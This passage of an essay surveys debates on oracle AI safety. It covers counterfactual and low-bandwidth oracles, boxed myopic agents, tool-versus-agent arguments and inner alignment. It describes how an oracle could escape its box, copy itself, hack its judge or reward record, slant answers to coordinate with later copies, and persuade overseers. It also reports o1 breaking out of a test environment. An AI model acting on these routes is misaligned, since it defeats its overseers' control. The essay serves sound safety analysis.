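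Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and unrestricted input. The dispute is therefore about how useful a restricted AI can be. Oracle designers deliberately give up some usefulness, so the reply applies better to their systems than to an AI managing a country's response to an epidemic.

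One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, the busy beaver, supports CSER because it shows that people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. Both versions of the paper report that the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps and that about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that no five-state machine does better. However, the proof came 35 years after the machine's discovery, and a five-state machine is tiny compared with any modern AI.

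Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed building AI from parts already proved safe, instead of testing arbitrary finished systems. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always halts. A checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs of length L bits, but this is hopeless in practice, since a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, already has some 10⁹⁰ possible values.

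Their more practical suggestion is to leave the network unchecked and add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The low-bandwidth oracle's approved list works in much the same way. Whatever the program calculates, users see only an entry from the list, so people have to check the entries but don't have to predict what the program will do. Undecidability doesn't prevent them from checking, although they can still misjudge an entry.

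Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can disappear when someone runs the network in a loop, as part of an agent. The loop might never end, and the filter checks only one output at a time. A counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps makes its safety decidable again, but the system may still be unsafe. An oracle that stops after one answer avoids the loop unless its users build one around it.

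### What the perfect box has to do

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not address the critics' premise that an AI could break through the barrier. They wrote "even assuming the boxing is perfect", and their model includes no action that corresponds to breaking through the hardware.

The counterfactual oracle depends more than it may seem to on the assumption that the AI stays confined. Erasing an answer prevents readers from acting on it and moving the share price, but an oracle that can reach the market some other way could still influence the price.

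For the share whose price will be either 4 or 8, the honest answer of 6 scores −4 on average in erased episodes. An oracle that could trade through a leak in the box might hold the price at 6 and score 0. In general, controlling the outcome would raise the oracle's average score in erased episodes by the variance V. If the probability of erasure is p, the expected gain before the random device runs is p · V, which is 0.04 here if one answer in 100 is erased. This is small, but a pure reward maximiser takes any gain that doesn't reduce its reward elsewhere. The gain disappears only when the oracle is already certain of the outcome, and people have little reason to ask about outcomes that are certain.

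The early shutdown gives only partial protection against a leak. The oracle needs time to work out its answer, and critics asked in 2019 why a very capable system could not use that time to copy itself elsewhere. An oracle that cared only about the current episode would not copy itself just to survive, but it would have a reason to make a copy that could move the share price. An erased episode also stays open until the judge learns the price, which takes three months in this example. Switching the oracle off during the wait would not stop a copy that had already escaped.

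The designers did much more about the risk that an oracle would persuade its guard to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that users may be as easy to persuade as Russell and McFadzean were, but their counterfactual oracle gains nothing by persuading them. Their low-bandwidth oracle is instead restricted to an approved list of answers. Alfonseca and colleagues, who cite the AI-box experiments as evidence that an oracle could manipulate people, likewise mention yes-or-no answers as a possible remedy.

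### The judge becomes something to protect

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the counterfactual oracle cannot manipulate its automated judge. Critics replied in 2019 that the design still depends on something the oracle cannot manipulate, now a machine instead of a person, and that the rule against reading erased answers makes failures hard to notice.

In an exchange with Wei Dai under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner compared the judge to a box. He argued that making the judge very hard to hack is like making the box's walls very strong, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai countered that "a simple distance metric" offers little to attack.

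The judge's exposure to attack depends on the question. To score a share price, the judge has to store one number, look up another, subtract and square. An eight-digit price carries less than 27 bits, which leaves very little room for an attack. An essay of 10,000 letters and spaces can carry about 47,500 bits, and a program that measures its similarity to another essay has many more parts that could go wrong. Engineers can test either judge with made-up answers before connecting it to the oracle. These tests should find ordinary faults but might miss one that only a carefully constructed answer would trigger.

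Wei Dai later added a note to the post saying that he had changed his mind about whether a secure judge makes reward hacking impossible. The discussion had turned to what a trained oracle might be trying to minimise. For a share price, there are at least three possibilities:

- The error that the judge records. An oracle with this aim would change the record if it could.
- The real difference between its answer and the price. This oracle would leave the record alone but might try to move the price.
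- The difference there would be if it had no influence on the price. This oracle has no reason to interfere with either.

While the box and the judge work, all three oracles give the same answers and get the same scores, so they cannot be told apart by their training record. They behave differently only when a safeguard fails, and then only the third oracle remains harmless. Wei Dai's defence of the judge therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed without weakening the oracle's motive to attack. One participant called the third oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce it.

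Another participant pointed out that ordinary training would not teach an oracle to tamper. Most training algorithms adjust a network in small steps that reduce its error, and they do not search for ways to alter the record of that error. But they would not correct tampering either, because an oracle that forced its recorded error to zero would stop receiving updates and keep whatever behavior it had.

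### A room that the agent has no reason to leave

In the design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, opening the door ends the agent's reward. The agent therefore has no reason to ask for release and may have a reason to argue against it. For example, if an operator felt unwell halfway through an episode, the agent might display a persuasive argument for staying.

The agent therefore has no incentive to leave through the door, but the walls still matter. If it could send out a signal that led outside events to raise its reward before the episode ended, the argument for its safety would fail. Later effects would be worthless to it, so in a two-hour episode it would gain nothing from hiring a helper who could not start until the next day. The walls have to prevent the agent from sending a signal out and benefiting from it within one episode, which is easier than confining a hostile superintelligence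 indefinitely. Shorter episodes make this easier still, but they leave less time for a useful conversation.

This holds only if the agent understands its situation correctly. An agent that believed its reward was the number in the computer's memory might try to escape anyway. The safety theorem does not specify when the agent will have abandoned that belief, and until it has, the room itself must keep the agent contained.

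The room does not prevent tampering inside it. The computer that stores the reward is in the room with the agent, so a flaw in the computer's software could let the agent change the reward without sending a signal through the walls. The operator who types in the reward is also there, and spends the whole episode reading what the agent writes, whereas the counterfactual oracle's judge could be in another building and receive only a single number from the oracle.

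## Objection three: oracles turn into agents

The objection that oracles turn into agents combines three claims:

- A capable oracle is already an agent inside, because it searches through possible outputs for the one with the best consequences.
- An oracle acquires aims that reach beyond its current answer.
- People turn oracles into agents because agents are more useful.

An oracle can avoid one of these problems and still have another. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall may have no aims and may not search by consequences, but a farmer can still connect it to the valves of an irrigation system.

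### Karnofsky's program for a planning tool

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent Tallinn a few lines of code to show that a planning tool need not contain anything that acts on the world. The code appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) and works as follows:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function that scores outcomes by how well they meet the request.
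2. Take each action on a list of all possible actions and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the predicted outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. At the end of the list, report the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky thought that existing people and computers could already do every step except prediction. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn chose prediction. Tallinn later called it "a rug" that hid every potential problem. He asked what the program would do with a very hard question, such as whether some other program ever halts, and what would keep it from doing damage while it worked on the answer. Karnofsky replied that people can estimate the results of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by applying a formula to data.

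Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* pointed out that no computer could run the loop over all possible actions. Suppose a hospital asks for a way to shorten waiting times. If a plan consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a trillion possible plans, and with 300 decisions there are about 10⁹⁰. Google Maps does not check every route either. Yudkowsky said he would build Google Maps with a method that estimates the remaining distance and explores promising routes first. Faster versions of this method guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest. The plan a user receives therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on what the user asked for.

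Karnofsky had suggested that engineers could copy the brain's way of making predictions and run it on better hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The planning ability people are born with wasn't enough, so the researchers had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a new algorithm. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner that outdoes humanity on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code, though he added that people do this without modifying themselves.

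This establishes that the planner needs a powerful search, but a powerful search is not yet an agent. Whether it becomes one depends on a detail that a commenter raised under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the 2012 essay. The prediction step could estimate what happens if people carry out the plan, or it could estimate what happens if the program prints the plan. Some invented numbers for the hospital show the difference:

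| Plan and description | Minutes saved if staff carry it out | Chance that they do | Expected minutes saved by printing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer breaks at night, described honestly | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| New rota, described honestly | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Fewer breaks at night, described as a new rota | 40 | 90% | 36 |

A program that assumes people will carry out its plan recommends fewer breaks and gains nothing by disguising the reduction, whereas a program that predicts how its printout will affect people would disguise it. Both could use the same loop and utility function, but the second is an agent that acts only through the sentences it prints.

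Karnofsky's code reads more naturally as the honest program. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argued that the reporting step would bring the problem back, because people would have to judge a complicated plan by its summary, and someone would have to tell the program what makes a summary good. If the rule is that people should later agree with the summary, a plan that rewires their minds until they agree would score perfectly. People also can't train the program by choosing between summaries of world-changing plans, since they don't know what the plans are. Toy problems and spot checks would help a little. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, and thought oracles were a more sensible approach.

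Some tasks need no choice of this kind. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any human translator. It would still be a translation app, and would not try to take over the world or even to become better at translating. Drexler imagined that many such services, including some that invent things, would arrive before any superintelligent agent. Translation suits his argument well because the quality of a translation doesn't depend on what its readers do next. A service that plans a public health campaign has to predict how people will respond, which makes it more like the program that disguised the hospital's plan.

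The oracle designers did not need to decide which tasks require an agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke model their oracle as "a reward-maximising agent", and Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, so both accept that the oracle may be an agent internally. This concession barely weakens their safety arguments, which concern what an agent could gain from a dangerous answer. If the system turns out to be a harmless calculator, the precautions were unnecessary. Some of the oracles' answers also avoid the problem of summaries, because a share price needs no explanation and people write every entry on the list from which a low-bandwidth oracle chooses. The boxed agent, however, can write whatever explanation will earn the most reward from its operator.

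### Plans that put the planner in charge

An oracle might help to make itself an agent even if it had no aims of its own. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, gave the argument in a few steps:

1. A user asks a tool for the best plan that the user's money, energy and influence will allow.
2. The user has one more resource, which is the tool itself.
3. A very intelligent tool could achieve most goals better by acting directly than by giving advice.
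4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

The hospital's tool might find that a new rota saves 20 minutes, while letting the software move staff between wards every minute saves 30. A tool that reported its findings accurately would recommend the second, and the hospital could refuse. But Armstrong noted that a plan need not make the change so obvious. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or have people consult it constantly and always follow its advice. He had made the point in 2012: "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences".

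One commenter objected that a tool told to do something and stop would simply stop, just as Google Maps does not send a driver to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent. He is right, but the hospital still has to carry out the plan. The argument becomes much more worrying if the tool also hides what the plan would do, which requires a program that chooses its words by their effects. Armstrong also granted that he had only a toy example in mind, and that "the real question" was how far it generalises to the real world.

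Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) repeats a related worry from Bostrom's 2014 book. An oracle's understanding of terms such as "resources" or "staying inside the box" may change as it learns more about the world. A rule that limited its aims at the start might then permit something its designers never considered.

The newer designs end the oracle's reward with the episode. An oracle that will receive nothing after Friday has no reason to arrange to be put in charge on Monday. This works less well against a plan that puts the oracle in charge before Friday. If a hospital rewards a low-bandwidth oracle based on waiting times over the next three months, the oracle could earn the highest reward by being given control of the wards for those months. The approved list protects against this, because the oracle can recommend taking control only if someone has included that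 option. The boxed agent's reward ends before anyone can carry out its advice, so it gains nothing from being put in charge outside the room.

### Whether an oracle would act for its later copies

Critics found another way aims might outlast an episode. In 2019 one pointed out that an intelligent oracle would realise that an almost identical version of itself would soon face a similar question. If it wanted that version to succeed, it would still want to escape, even though it would be switched off first.

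The simplest reply is that designers choose what the oracle values, and can reward it only for its current answer. An oracle that doesn't care how its successors do has no reason to help them for their sake. But it may still cooperate with them for its own benefit, depending on its decision theory, the rule it uses to make choices based on its beliefs and values.

Suppose an oracle answers one question a day, and each day's copy maximizes only that day's reward, which is normally 0.6. A copy can slant its answer so that people ask an easier question the next day. This lowers its own reward by 0.1 and raises the next copy's reward by 0.3.

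Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects its choice causes. Today's copy cannot change what yesterday's copy did, so it would lose 0.1 by slanting its answer and gain nothing. It therefore answers honestly, as does every other copy, and each receives 0.6.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its program. If the program slants its answers, then yesterday's copy slanted too, and today's copy receives 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 if the program is honest. So every copy slants its answer, although each cares only about its own day. Over a year, the slanted answers could add up to the kind of long-term steering that an episodic reward is meant to prevent.

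Making erasures rare does not remove a counterfactual oracle's incentive to slant its answers. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so rare erasures shrink what it loses by slanting and what it gains in the same proportion. If 1% of answers are erased, yesterday's slanted answer had a 99% chance of reaching people and making today's question easier. Slanting therefore increases the oracle's expected reward, because the gain (0.99 × 0.3) is greater than the loss (0.1).

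Participants in the 2019 discussion concluded that the design seems to need causal decision theory or something similar. They also noticed that switching an oracle off does not by itself give it short-term aims, since its reward has to express them. Armstrong and O'Rourke require an episodic reward but do not specify a decision theory, so their mechanism defeats the claim about lasting aims only for some kinds of reasoner. Cohen and colleagues are more exact, defining an agent that maximises the expected reward for the rest of the episode, given the full record of earlier episodes. It treats its past choices as facts it can no longer affect, so it reasons like the causal copy. Both answers concern idealised reasoners, and a trained network might not adopt its reward as a goal.

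### Why people would want the agent

The claim about people's behaviour does not depend on what goes on inside the oracle. On 25 May 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to turn his tool into an agent by adding a loop that keeps consulting it. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that only sends data over the internet might achieve less than a well-funded human.

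Tallinn then said that if several groups owned such tools, each would be under pressure to improve its tool's predictions, spend less time waiting for people to ask the next question, and sabotage its rivals. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but disagreed about its importance. He thought the first reckless owner would probably win before a race among reckless owners could develop, and would use the tool to invent weapons instead of letting it act on its own. He also expected developers to ask a tool how it could be improved and then consider its suggestions, as people do with Google Maps. A person stays in charge of the tool in both forecasts, though neither makes it sound safe.

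Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy warned in their 2014 survey of proposals for reducing AI risk that an oracle's owners would have many reasons to turn it into an agent that acts on its own. Branwen made this case most fully two years later, with one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose the hospital's software needs one minute to propose a change and a manager needs nine minutes to approve it. Making the software instantaneous would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, whereas removing the manager would cut it to one. So the better the software becomes, the more the hospital gains by letting it act alone. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions,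 so speeding up the program can at most double the firm's trading speed.

Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, lower-ranked players did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may delay agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

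Branwen also argued, more surprisingly, that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose only to answer questions. It can also decide which data to collect and how long to think about each problem. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often reach a conclusion with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Bostrom had warned that sufficiently capable tools would begin to find dangerous, creative plans. Branwen instead argued that tools needed such creativity to become that capable.

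This argument covers a very wide range of "actions", including those of attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that control how much weight each piece of the input gets. A translation program can give more weight to one word of a sentence without choosing a translation for its effect on the reader. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect capable systems to make many choices internally, but weaker reason to expect them to have aims in the outside world. A later critic of the essay accepted that people would build agents, but thought that most of the agents' intelligence would come from large models trained to make predictions from fixed data, so that an agent could be a predictor with a fairly simple program on top.

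Neither Armstrong and O'Rourke nor Cohen and colleagues address what competitors will do. Their proofs concern one system used by people who follow the rules. Earlier papers had the same gap. One critic reviewed papers on confinement from 2010 to 2016, including the survey by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and found that they discussed only whether confinement could work. Readers could easily conclude that one successfully confined AI would make the world safe, even if a rival built an agent soon afterwards.

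Another participant in that discussion replied that the people doing useful work on oracles all understood this. In his view, letting several organisations have oracles for a long time would end in disaster, and the researchers were asking what someone could achieve as the only owner of an oracle for six months. He said they avoided writing this in academic papers because it would sound like a request to let them run the world. The critic found this plausible but thought the omission had harmed popular discussion. If the explanation is correct, the plan requires a safe oracle, a trustworthy owner, a lead over everyone else and something worth asking during those six months.

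### Using an oracle to prepare for agents

One answer to the question of what to ask was already available in Karnofsky's 2012 essay. He thought a tool AI might help researchers so much with the safety of agents that all earlier work on Friendly AI would become irrelevant. In his 2019 defence of oracle research, Steven Byrnes also drew on the idea that a safe oracle could help people design safe agents.

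Oracles can serve a purpose even if agents are certain to replace them. An oracle needs to be useful only until researchers have the answers they want, so it doesn't have to compete with agents for customers indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues expect that an operator could ask their boxed agent for research proposals. They think that an agent given enough data about cancer, for example, could learn to predict the effects of treatments and suggest groundbreaking research, even if its human mentor knew little about the subject. The operator could instead supply data about AI systems and ask for research proposals about those.

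The proposal depends on people recognising a good answer, but in a short report an agent that only appears safe might look as good as one that is. A good answer may also bring agents closer, since a detailed explanation of how to build a safe agent will contain much of what is needed to build an unsafe one. In 2011 Tallinn agreed that a team with good AI tools might overtake the institute's research, but said that nobody should count on such a team without a plausible account of how it would come about. He had also found that developers of specialised AI were usually unaware of the safety problem.

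### From chatbots to agents

Large language models, which learn to predict text, provided a test of both sides' arguments. They began as something close to Karnofsky's tools. A user typed a request, the model produced text, and the user decided what to do with it. In June 2020, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-3 to outside developers, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it act by itself. This was almost exactly Tallinn's "master" program, and it appeared within about a month. Connecting a language model to something that acts was both easy and tempting, contrary to what Karnofsky had expected of tools.

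The early attempts worked badly, and in April 2023 people were still arguing about who had been right. One participant in an online discussion thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than supporters of tools had expected yet showed surprisingly little agency. Another expected agents to arrive unless people coordinated to prevent them. He said he would admit to being very wrong if, after another five years without such coordination, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or keep learning as they worked.

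Companies released the first widely available agents well before that deadline. AISafety.info's *5*, an introductory article on AI that pursues goals, mentions two of them. OpenAI's Operator uses a web browser with clicks and keystrokes, much as a person would, and Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude a feature called "computer use". If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems act because users want this and it makes business sense, as Branwen would have predicted. These products are strong evidence that people will turn question-answering systems into agents, but little evidence of whether an oracle would have become one if its owners had left it alone.

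If Anyone Builds It also argues that engineers cannot simply decide to keep their systems docile, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It mentions that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that did not work, and that another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. Both cases bear on the claim that capable systems search for outputs by their consequences, since each system found a step that nobody had specifically requested because it helped with the task. But these systems were already working on tasks that involved more than answering a question, and neither case shows an aim that outlasts the current task, because the unexpected step served that task.

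After seeing GPT-3, Branwen added to the 2016 essay that the model could imitate agents convincingly, although it had learned only by predicting text people had already written. Much of that text describes people who want things and plan how to get them, so a good predictor of it must be able to continue a plan. This blurs the distinction Karnofsky's program depended on. A language model may contain no loop that scores actions and still print a plan that such a loop might have chosen, along with the kind of persuasive text written by someone who wants the plan to succeed.

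### Scientist AI, a predictor built to stay one

Some researchers responded to these developments by trying again to build a capable system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI". It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to express how uncertain they are, so that if two theories fit the data equally well, the answer takes account of both. Cohen had earlier designed the boxed myopic agent with Vellambi and Hutter. Bengio later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

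Armstrong and O'Rourke accepted that an oracle may be an agent inside and removed its reasons for misbehaving. Bengio and colleagues dispute that it has to be an agent. Their system should answer the hospital by estimating how likely each plan is to shorten waits, and the correct estimate depends on the data and the theories, whatever the staff do after reading it. The system is closer to the version of Karnofsky's program that assumes people carry out the plan. It is also meant to describe human behaviour without imitating it, which would avoid the problem that Branwen noticed in GPT-3. Nobody yet knows whether engineers can train a system to do this accurately at the level of the best language models. This matters commercially as well, since few people would use a predictor much weaker than the available agents.

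Unlike the oracle designers, Bengio and colleagues also plan for other people building agents. Besides helping scientists, including those who work on AI safety, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high. The hospital could then let software move its staff around without a manager approving every change, which answers part of the economic argument for removing people. But the guardrail protects only those who install it. Someone could also use the same estimates to choose actions. A loop that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, and then carries it out, would be another of Tallinn's master programs.

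## Objection four: safety has to come from the AI's goals

A box limits what an oracle can do without changing what it aims at. The critics expected such limits to fail sooner or later, and this led them to doubt that oracles were worth building at all. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Limits on what an AI can do or say will fail against a system much more intelligent than the people who set them.
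2. So the AI's goals have to make it safe.
3. Writing safe goals for an oracle is about as hard as writing them for any other AI.
4. So people gain little by building an oracle instead of some other AI.

Suppose a city uses an AI to predict how high its river will rise on Saturday. According to this argument, limiting the AI to printing a number does not make the city much safer. An AI with bad aims would find a way around that limit, while the city could let an AI with good aims operate the floodgates.

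### Where the argument comes from

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that capability control is at best a temporary aid, because people will have to learn to shape a superintelligent AI's goals unless they intend to keep it locked up forever.

His 2012 survey with Armstrong and Sandberg had already discussed a "friendly" oracle, which people could trust because its goals were good. For the city, such an oracle would have to weigh lives against property, judge whether a warning might cause a panic, and decide how much harm an unnecessary evacuation would do. An AI that operated the floodgates would have to weigh the same things, so the oracle's goals would be no easier to write than that AI's.

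Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he wrote that he would want mostly the same team for a planning oracle as for an AI that acts. Both systems need a model of the world and some way to find "the user" in it. He compared the supposed difference in skills to the idea that someone who improves sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company. If the oracle never modified itself, the team could skip the problems of self-modification, but he counted these as only one part of the work.

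The 2012 survey nevertheless concluded that making an oracle safe is "strictly simpler than the general AI safety problem". There is good reason to think it can't be harder, because a city that had a safe AI of any kind could restrict it to answering questions and would then have a safe oracle. A safe oracle, however, might not be safe if it controlled the floodgates. But "strictly simpler" does not mean much simpler, and Yudkowsky could have accepted the phrase while still expecting most of the work to be the same.

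Bostrom's book is also less pessimistic about oracles than the argument requires. He thought it might be easier to specify a goal limited to answering questions than a goal for acting in the world generally. But he warned that an AI whose only goal was to give accurate answers would have a reason to make sure people asked it easy questions. Nobody in the debate had written out an oracle's goal in full, which would have shown how much it had to contain.

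### A goal without human values

In their design for a counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rorke accept that safety has to come from the AI's goals, at least when the oracle is perfectly contained. They assume it has unlimited intelligence, let it write any answer, and change only its reward.

In these designs, the AI's goals don't have to contain human values. To reward an oracle that forecasts a river's level, the city needs a gauge, a random device and a program that subtracts one number from another. The oracle's goal is to guess what the gauge will read if nobody sees the guess. That goal includes no preference about whether the city floods. People can read the forecasts safely, even though the oracle doesn't care about them, because it gains nothing by influencing them.

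A goal this narrow would normally be dangerous. An AI that acted in the world and whose only goal was to predict the river correctly might take over the floodgates and hold the water at the level it had predicted. The city prevents the oracle from influencing the river through its scored forecasts by locking them in a safe for a week before comparing them with the gauge. This wouldn't work for an AI that controlled the floodgates, because opening one changes the river whether or not anyone sees it. The simple goal is therefore usable only because the system acts through answers, which is a substantial advantage of building an oracle.

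The city still has to supply the values, by deciding which questions to ask and what to do with the forecasts. This division of labour works well for "How high will the river rise?" but badly for "What should we do about the flood?" An automated judge cannot score an answer to the second question until someone has decided what counts as a good result.

The city could try to avoid the second question by asking for a forecast for each possible plan. With ten floodgates, each open or shut, there are 1,024 plans. Like the funder who promised to support two random teams, the city would have to promise to carry out a random plan after an erasure, which would mean setting its floodgates at random during a flood. Few cities would agree to this, even if an erasure were unlikely.

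Yudkowsky was writing about planning oracles, like the one Karnofsky had sketched, which have to understand what the user wants before they can recommend anything. He claimed that their goals would be nearly as hard to write as those of an AI that acts, and he may still be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke have shown that an oracle doesn't need human values to forecast things people can measure, and a good deal of useful work consists of such forecasts.

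### Whether the approved list is an exception

The low-bandwidth oracle looks like a counterexample to the claim that limits on capability fail. Suppose the city approves four answers: below 3 metres, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and above 5. A more intelligent oracle might get past a stronger lock or write a more persuasive message, but it can still give only one of those four answers. If the oracle can't escape its box and the city is right that all four answers are safe, then any single answer is safe, however intelligent the oracle is.

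The exception holds only for the first question. Once the city asks a second, its safety depends partly on the oracle's goals, so this design also needs an episodic reward. The list then plays the supporting role that Bostrom gave capability control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter similarly combine the two methods, because their sealed room protects people only if the agent has no goals for what happens after the door opens.

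The list does keep human values out of the oracle's goals. The people who approve the answers judge for themselves what would be harmful, and nobody has to turn that judgment into a formula.

### An answer to Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2012, Yudkowsky challenged anyone who thought oracles were simple. "Show me any attempted specification", he wrote, and he would point to its vague parts and ask for mathematics. Once the design was definite enough, he would show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He wanted a judge because most inventors, when he explained a flaw, said that of course they hadn't meant that. He named Hutter as a rare exception. Hutter had defined AIXI so precisely that, after some discussion with people from the Singularity Institute, he recognised that it would kill its users and take control of its reward button. Hutter's 2019 paper on the boxed agent began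 from much the same admission.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper is a good test of the challenge. Yudkowsky complained about designs that use vague terms, have a best solution nobody intended, or are far from a working system.

The counterfactual oracle is specified precisely enough to avoid most of the gaps that Yudkowsky found in Karnofsky's planner. The river oracle doesn't need to understand the user, because the city specifies the gauge and the date. It doesn't need to explain its answer, which is just a number. Once it has a forecast for the river, finding the best answer is easy. The remaining gap is prediction, which Armstrong and O'Rourke take for granted. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on how the oracle predicts, but its method may well affect whether the system is dangerous while it is working.

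The proof requires that a hidden answer have no effect on the outcome, but the design's instructions specify only that nobody reads it. Without reading the answer, a technician could notice that this week's hidden file is 50 times longer than usual and telephone the flood office. Engineers would have to enforce the stricter condition.

The low-bandwidth oracle is vaguer. Its estimate of the shortest dangerous message is unexplained and its rewards are subjective, and Yudkowsky would have had many questions about both.

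The derivation proves that, within its model, no unintended solution scores better than the honest answer, so a critic has to look for something the model leaves out. Commenters in 2019 found several omissions, including the possibility that a hostile AI takes over the judge. The discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* includes two stranger ones.

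In Wei Dai's example, an oracle comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation whose makers will at some point change the number used to score it. It would then give the answer that suited them. A real-world oracle with the same belief would give the same answer, and real people would read it. The example works because the formula makes the oracle's best answer the value it expects, so the reward makes it report its beliefs honestly but cannot make those beliefs sensible.

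A commenter, Ofer, gave the other example. An oracle that cares only about its present score might get someone to run many copies of it under conditions where a perfect score is almost certain. If it can't tell which copy it is, it is then probably one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behavior if it appeared during training. Both examples are far-fetched, but they are the kind of failure Yudkowsky had promised to find, and neither can be seen from the algebra.

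Yudkowsky expected a clarified design to be a hundred light years from a working system instead of a thousand. The counterfactual oracle's reward is much closer than that, because any team that can train a forecaster can hide one answer in 100 and train only on the hidden ones. But nobody in 2017 had the unlimited intelligence the design is supposed to make safe, and we can learn little about it from a network that forecasts the profits of 26 invented companies. The boxed agent has the opposite problem, because Cohen and colleagues defined its intelligence completely but no computer could run it.

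### The reward and the goal that a system learns

A more serious weakness than any of these is that the derivation assumes the oracle wants the reward its designers give it. This is true by definition in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, because they model a reward maximiser, but it need not be true of a trained network. The 2012 survey had warned about relying on feedback to teach an oracle its goals, and the new designs rely on it when engineers build them as trained networks.

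In 2019, researchers began to call this the inner alignment problem. Training searches for a network that scores well on one objective. If that network itself searches for outputs that achieve some objective, the two objectives may differ. Training can reveal the difference only when the objectives lead to different answers, so a river oracle whose objective was accuracy across all its forecasts could pass for one whose objective was accuracy in today's forecast alone. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes a similar point about oracles trained on historical data, where many ways of answering fit the same data and can diverge afterwards.

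The new designs depend most on one part of the intended goal, that the oracle should care only about the current episode. The commenters under Wei Dai's post disagreed about whether training would produce this. Ofer described a training method that looks episodic but isn't. It leaves the network unchanged after each successful episode and scrambles it completely after each failure. After a long run, the surviving network will probably be one whose behavior also helps it succeed in *future* episodes, perhaps by arranging for easy questions. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, gave a more realistic example, population-based training, which can explicitly reward performance across episodes.

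Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. Wei Dai explained why. Suppose a river oracle gives its future scores a weight w, and slants today's forecast by 2w metres to get easier questions later. The slant adds (2w)², or 4w², to today's squared error. With w = 1 the extra error is 4, and with w = 0.1 it is 0.04, so each adjustment should make the oracle a little more short-sighted. (The pressure fades as w approaches zero, so a trace of long-term interest could survive.)

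Hubinger wasn't convinced. In reinforcement learning, a system often learns to value later rewards in an episode slightly less than immediate ones, and to value nothing after the episode ends. He thought this sudden cutoff was less natural than continuing to discount. A system that has learned to care about Thursday a bit less than Wednesday may go on to care about the following Monday, particularly if its actions this week affect what happens then. Wei Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained on labelled examples need not have any later steps in an episode from which to learn discounting. That is a good reply for forecasters, but it doesn't help the boxed agent, which plans over a whole conversation.

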